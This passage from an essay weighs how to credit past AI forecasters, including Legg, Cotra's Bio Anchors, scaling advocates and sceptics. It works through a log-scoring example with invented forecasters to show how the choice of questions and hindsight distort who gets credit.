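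The belief they shared also had large practical consequences. Someone deciding in 2010 whether to start working on AI safety mainly needed to know whether AGI might arrive within a few decades, and how it would be built hardly mattered. People who expected brain-inspired agents and people who expected scaled-up networks would both have started at once, while a sceptic would have waited.

DeepMind and OpenAI both bet early on deep learning, which seems a good reason for them to share credit for being right about it. That shared bet doesn't help anyone choose between them now, because few people still doubt that neural networks are the leading approach. Researchers instead argue about whether continual learning needs a new idea and how far reinforcement learning will scale, which are much closer to the questions on which the two groups differed.

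### Credit for good reasons

Branwen is stricter, writing in the same comment that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that Legg had been wrong about important things as well. According to Branwen, half of Legg's optimism came from extrapolating computing power, as Moravec had done, and half from enthusiasm for the neuroscience of the mid-2000s, which seemed to show how the brain works. On this view, DeepMind would only have to use the growing compute and combine the modules. But Branwen argued that most of that neuroscience-inspired work is now forgotten or abandoned, and that the transformer is even less based on the brain than most designs.

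On this view, a forecaster's reasons matter because people act on them. Legg's predicted date gave DeepMind a reason to hurry, but the neuroscience influenced what it built, and it spent most of a decade on agents that played games. An investor who trusted the plan because of the date would have funded the wrong experiments. Reasons also show how lucky a correct forecast was. If half the support for a forecast collapses and the forecast still comes true, the forecaster could easily have been wrong.

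The criticism applies better to Legg's design than to his date. He settled on the date before he turned to neuroscience and did not change it afterwards, which is hard to explain if neuroscience was half of his case. Branwen also wrote before the first reasoning models appeared. The reinforcement learning in Legg's design looks better now than it did in 2023, though the neuroscience does not.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* is nearly the reverse of Legg's case. She estimated how much compute AGI would need, using several guesses based on biology, such as the amount of calculation a human brain does. She also estimated how quickly developers were gaining compute, counting better algorithms as extra compute, and worked out when they would have enough. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can give the forecast a final score, but it now looks far too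 late.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander judges that most of Ajeya Cotra's premises were impressively accurate. She expected progress to come from scaling, and she was close on how fast spending would grow and the price of compute would fall. But she was far off on algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year and which improved by about 200 per cent. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7 times a year instead of the expected 3.6 times. A millionfold increase takes about eleven years at the slower rate and less than six at the faster one. A similar model with the corrected numbers gives AGI in 2030.

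Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 OpenAI study of how much less compute it took to match AlexNet at recognising images. The task was old and fairly easy, and researchers had already made the simplest improvements on it. She then adjusted the estimate towards slower progress. She had warned readers that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

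Legg's date was good, but he was partly mistaken about what the machine would be like. Cotra had a good picture of the machine, but her date was probably about twenty years late, and someone who planned a career around it would have been worse off than someone who followed Legg's. Her readers could still see which number caused the error, and once better data came in they could replace it and keep the rest, which isn't possible with a date given on its own.

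### Credit for the outcome

Others think that reasons should count for little. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) prompted an online exchange about exactly this. One commenter recalled an argument for expecting AGI to take a long time, which people made between about 2018 and 2021:

1. OpenAI had reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months.
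2. If that continued, a single training run would cost around a trillion dollars by 2025.
3. Nobody could pay that, so the trend would have to break, and unless AGI arrived first, an "AI winter" of low funding and slow progress would follow.

The arithmetic was sound, but it probably overestimated how fast compute was growing. The commenter put the real doubling time at between six and ten months. Over seven years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 27 million, while doubling every eight months multiplies it by only about 1,400. Companies could therefore keep scaling for much longer. They also got more out of each unit of compute than the 2020 scaling law had suggested, as DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed.

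Another participant agreed that this had been a good argument at the time, but said that the people who predicted short timelines were right and deserved the credit. The first commenter accepted this and saw little sense in giving people "credit for being wrong for legible reasons", meaning reasons that others can inspect and follow.

There are good objections to giving credit only for clearly stated reasons. A fluent person can always produce a respectable argument, and respectable arguments tend to favour whatever the field already believes. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen mocked the calm, authoritative tone in which experts explained why nothing dramatic would happen, and noted that such experts never make numerical predictions that could prove false. The rule also gives no credit to people whose judgement comes from long practice. Sutskever was right when he told Amodei that the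 models "just want to learn", though he gave no argument that a sceptic could check.

The legible argument also had a gap that a reader could have spotted in 2019. It showed that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, which means only that growth had to slow. To predict a winter, the argument needed another reason, such as investors losing interest when growth slowed.

Rewarding people for outcomes is a poor way to reward skill when the event is rare, because one success is weak evidence of skill. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, used a formal model to show that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They found results consistent with this in two laboratory experiments and in forecasts by professionals. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals are more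 likely to make such predictions, so someone who gets one right may not do so again.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a field has 90 careful forecasters and 10 excitable ones, and something extreme happens. Each careful forecaster had a 5 per cent chance of having predicted it, and each excitable one had a 50 per cent chance, because they predict extreme things all the time. On average, 4.5 careful people and 5 excitable people predicted it, so more than half of those who were right come from the worst tenth of forecasters.

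Readers should look at all of Legg's and Moravec's dated forecasts, including the misses on proto-AGI and robots, though these misses don't show that either man was merely excitable. Outcomes seem a fair basis for awarding prizes, but when deciding whom to believe about the next question, it helps to know why someone was right last time, because the reasons show which new questions resemble the old one.

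### A worked example with invented forecasters

Suppose that in 2016 three forecasters gave probabilities for what would be true by 2022. The forecasters and their numbers are invented. One expects AGI to come from agents that learn by acting, one believes in scaling, and one is a sceptic. Each probability is conditional on the events in the rows above it.

| What happens by 2022 | Agent-minded | Scaling-minded | Sceptic |
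|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks lead AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The most general system learned mainly from text | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The gains came mainly from scaling a known method | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, a forecaster who gave it 100 per cent scores 0, one who gave it 50 per cent scores −1, and one who gave it 25 per cent scores −2. A forecaster's total over several questions is the sum of the scores.

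Suppose all three things happen. The agent-minded forecaster loses 0.15 points on neural networks, 3.32 on text and 1.74 on scaling, for a total of about −5.2. The scaling-minded forecaster gets −1.5 and the sceptic −5.6. Because the probabilities are conditional, multiplying each forecaster's three probabilities gives the chance they assigned to the whole sequence, which is 36 per cent for the scaling-minded forecaster, 2.7 per cent for the agent-minded one and 2 per cent for the sceptic.

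On neural networks alone, the agent-minded and scaling-minded forecasters tie. On all three questions, the agent-minded forecaster barely beats the sceptic.

We can add a fourth question, whether reinforcement learning proves essential by 2025, and assume that it does. The agent-minded forecaster gave this a probability of 0.9, the scaling-minded one 0.4 and the sceptic 0.3.

| Questions scored | Agent-minded | Scaling-minded | Sceptic |
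|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks only | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Text and scaling only | −5.1 | −1.3 | −4.6 |
| Neural networks, text and scaling | −5.2 | −1.5 | −5.6 |
| Neural networks and reinforcement learning | −0.3 | −1.5 | −2.7 |
| All four | −5.4 | −2.8 | −7.4 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, but the ranking changes. Someone who favoured DeepMind could choose the questions about neural networks and reinforcement learning, and the agent-minded forecaster would win easily. If the questions covered only text and scaling, that forecaster would come last, behind a sceptic who had no theory of AI progress but had been less sure that text would fail.

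The number of questions on each subject also affects who leads. The scaling-minded forecaster leads by 3.7 points before the fourth question, which cuts that lead by about 1.2. Four questions that each cut it by that much would put the agent-minded forecaster ahead. But four questions about reasoning models, coding agents, web-browsing agents and theorem provers would largely be about the same event. After the first came true, a sensible believer in scaling would raise the probability of the rest, so the lead would shrink more slowly.

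Early believers also deserve more credit than later ones with the same opinion. By 2016, after AlphaGo, it no longer took much courage to back neural networks. To use invented figures again, if a believer then gave neural networks a 0.9 chance of success and the field gave them 0.5, the believer gains 0.8 points on the field. In 2010 a believer might have said 0.7 when the field said 0.05, and would gain 3.8 points for the same answer.

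The example makes everyone look more foresighted than they were in one respect, because the forecasters are given the right questions. In 2016 few people would have thought to ask whether the most general system would learn mainly from text. The big survey of machine learning researchers that year did not include that question. Even one safety researcher who had thought of scaling had not connected it to a date. The researcher later recalled giving about 20 per cent in 2016 to the idea that scaling up deep learning might be enough for AGI, while still expecting AGI after 2035.

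People who score old debates have to write the questions themselves, after the event. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who did much to popularise the idea that AI could be catastrophic, debated how suddenly AI would take off. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tries to judge whose predictions were better, and one reader commented that the scorer seemed to be interpreting Hanson's predictions in ways Hanson would not have accepted. Some of Hanson's claims were clear enough to score. For example, he expected AI systems to be able to use CYC, a hand-built database of common sense, well before they could read ordinary human writing, and language models proved him wrong. Much of the rest of the debate was too vague to score.

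Forecasters are easier to judge fairly when the questions are fixed in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts of benchmark scores with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7 per cent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 62 per cent and the result was 82 per cent. Such questions make it clear who was most accurate, but a forecaster could have done well on all of them by extending trends, without any opinion on whether the gains would come from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

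### Credit for language models

People who merge the two bets credit DeepMind's founders with foreseeing language models, even though DeepMind's business plan had dismissed the idea that language is intelligence expressed. GPT-2 did meet the part about basic language in Legg's 2011 forecast of a proto-AGI, but Legg did not single out language in that forecast.

A reader who believes the merged story will trust Hassabis too much on what systems trained on text cannot do, a subject on which he was clearly wrong, as he admits. His record on reinforcement learning and on search in games is far better. Yudkowsky once credited him more usefully, for boldly and correctly predicting that deep learning would succeed and that he could beat the game of Go. Neither prediction is about language, so they don't give him special authority on the limits of training on text.

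Some people make the opposite mistake and dismiss all of Hassabis's reservations because he was wrong about text. He has been much more accurate about what today's models lack than he was about language. Continual learning was on his list in 2017, and he still counts it as unsolved in 2026.

### Credit for the lonely bet of 2010

Branwen's list of the few people who could have predicted the 2010s includes Legg, Sutskever and Amodei. Sutskever belongs there because he was training networks to generate text by 2011. Amodei's first job in AI was at Baidu in 2014, two years after AlexNet. In the 2023 comment, Branwen called him "a relative late-comer who has published little", which fits these dates better than the earlier list does.

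Amodei's achievement was to notice a regular pattern in experiments and trust it further than other people did. This is a valuable skill, but it differs from seeing promise in a method before it works. His record makes him a good guide to where a measured curve will go over the next few years, but a less reliable one to events for which nobody has a curve, such as when AI will do most of the work of a research laboratory.

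Anthropic, the company he co-founded, has made a forecast of this second kind, predicting powerful AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance at about 6 per cent, under the definition of powerful AI that its writer thought Anthropic meant. The writer thought Anthropic deserved some credit for predicting anything at all, but wished it had been more precise and had included predictions for the years in between. Redwood also took a risk with its forecast. Its log score will be −4.1 if powerful AI arrives by early 2027 under that definition, and −0.1 if it doesn't.

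### Credit to laboratories instead of people

OpenAI and DeepMind don't hold beliefs the way people do, and their staff change. Radford's small group did the early work on text while most of OpenAI's largest runs trained agents. Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, who produced the scaling law and GPT-3, left with Amodei to found Anthropic. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's forecasts today come largely from people who did not make its 2020 bet on scaling.

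Readers who credit the laboratory will trust that forecast because of someone else's record. They will also miss that the people who made the bet together now disagree. Sutskever says that the field has returned to an age of research, while Amodei still talks about smooth exponential progress. Readers can't use the view of the people who were right about GPT-3 as a guide, because those people no longer share one view.

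Merging the two bets also makes DeepMind look more uniform than it was. Researchers such as Jack Rae worked on language models there for years despite Hassabis's doubts about text. In 2019, Rae would have been a better guide than Hassabis to how far such models might go.

### The precursors and the failures

Histories of the two laboratories tend to leave out everyone else, including Moravec and the researchers at Google and Baidu. This makes foresight look like a talent of a few company founders, and readers may conclude that only people inside leading laboratories can see what is coming. Those people do see unpublished results early, but they are also raising money on the strength of their forecasts.

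Outsiders have sometimes forecast AI very well. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a blog post about what AI would look like up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got it all right, with some exceptions. For example, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The article reviews this record to introduce *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI speeds up AI research until it produces superintelligence. His earlier success is a good reason to read the new scenario, but it supports the scenario only in part, because most of what he got right concerned the steady spread of language models, and a runaway acceleration in research is a different sort of event.

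People whose forecasts failed are even easier to forget. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Many others have given dates since. A reader who knows only about Moravec and Legg will think that extrapolating hardware is a reliable way to date AGI, but nobody has counted how many people used similar reasoning and were wrong. Until someone does, both men should get somewhat less credit for their dates, although Legg's willingness to publish the same forecast year after year counts in his favour.

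Hindsight leads people to claim predictions they didn't make. Two years after GPT-3, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalled that people first saw the GPT-3 paper as a disappointment. Within about six months, researchers were scrambling to explain that they had predicted it all along. If we accept such recollections, we can't tell who actually foresaw the result, so only dated forecasts should count.

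The usual story also leaves out people who worried about AI early but underestimated neural networks. The most prominent is Yudkowsky, who worried earlier and more loudly than Legg, Hassabis, Sutskever or Amodei, the four whose examples can make it look as if worrying about AI went together with understanding neural networks. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone past the point he thought transformers would reach, and accepted that his intuition had been wrong. His defenders reply that he never denied that neural networks could work, and objected to them mainly because nobody could see inside them well enough to make them safe. Even on that account, he did not foresee how far they would go.

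This matters because people use technical success as evidence about danger. In his 2022 post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's past claims to ask how far others should defer to him on risk, and acknowledged that his examples were cherry-picked. He worried about "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring, and about newcomers who may not know how widely opinions vary. One critic answered that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. Another participant replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without having probabilities that deserve unusual weight.

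The same caution applies to the people who were right about scaling. Branwen's 2023 comment cites a conversation from 2013 in which Amodei seemed to expect that neural networks would have no particular goals, or that people could easily confine them to answering questions. Another commenter asked whether language models had turned out much like that. Branwen thought they hadn't, and developers have since trained the models into agents that act on computers. Whatever Amodei now thinks about AI risk, his record on scaling is very weak evidence that he is right about it.

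Carlsmith, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent in 2021 and soon more than doubled his estimate, wrote that we should notice when people were wrong but not make fun of them for changing their minds. If admitting a mistake ruins a forecaster's reputation, forecasters will hide their mistakes, and readers will lose their best evidence about whom to trust. Hassabis's admission that he misjudged language is more useful than a claim to have foreseen everything, because it shows readers where to discount his opinion.
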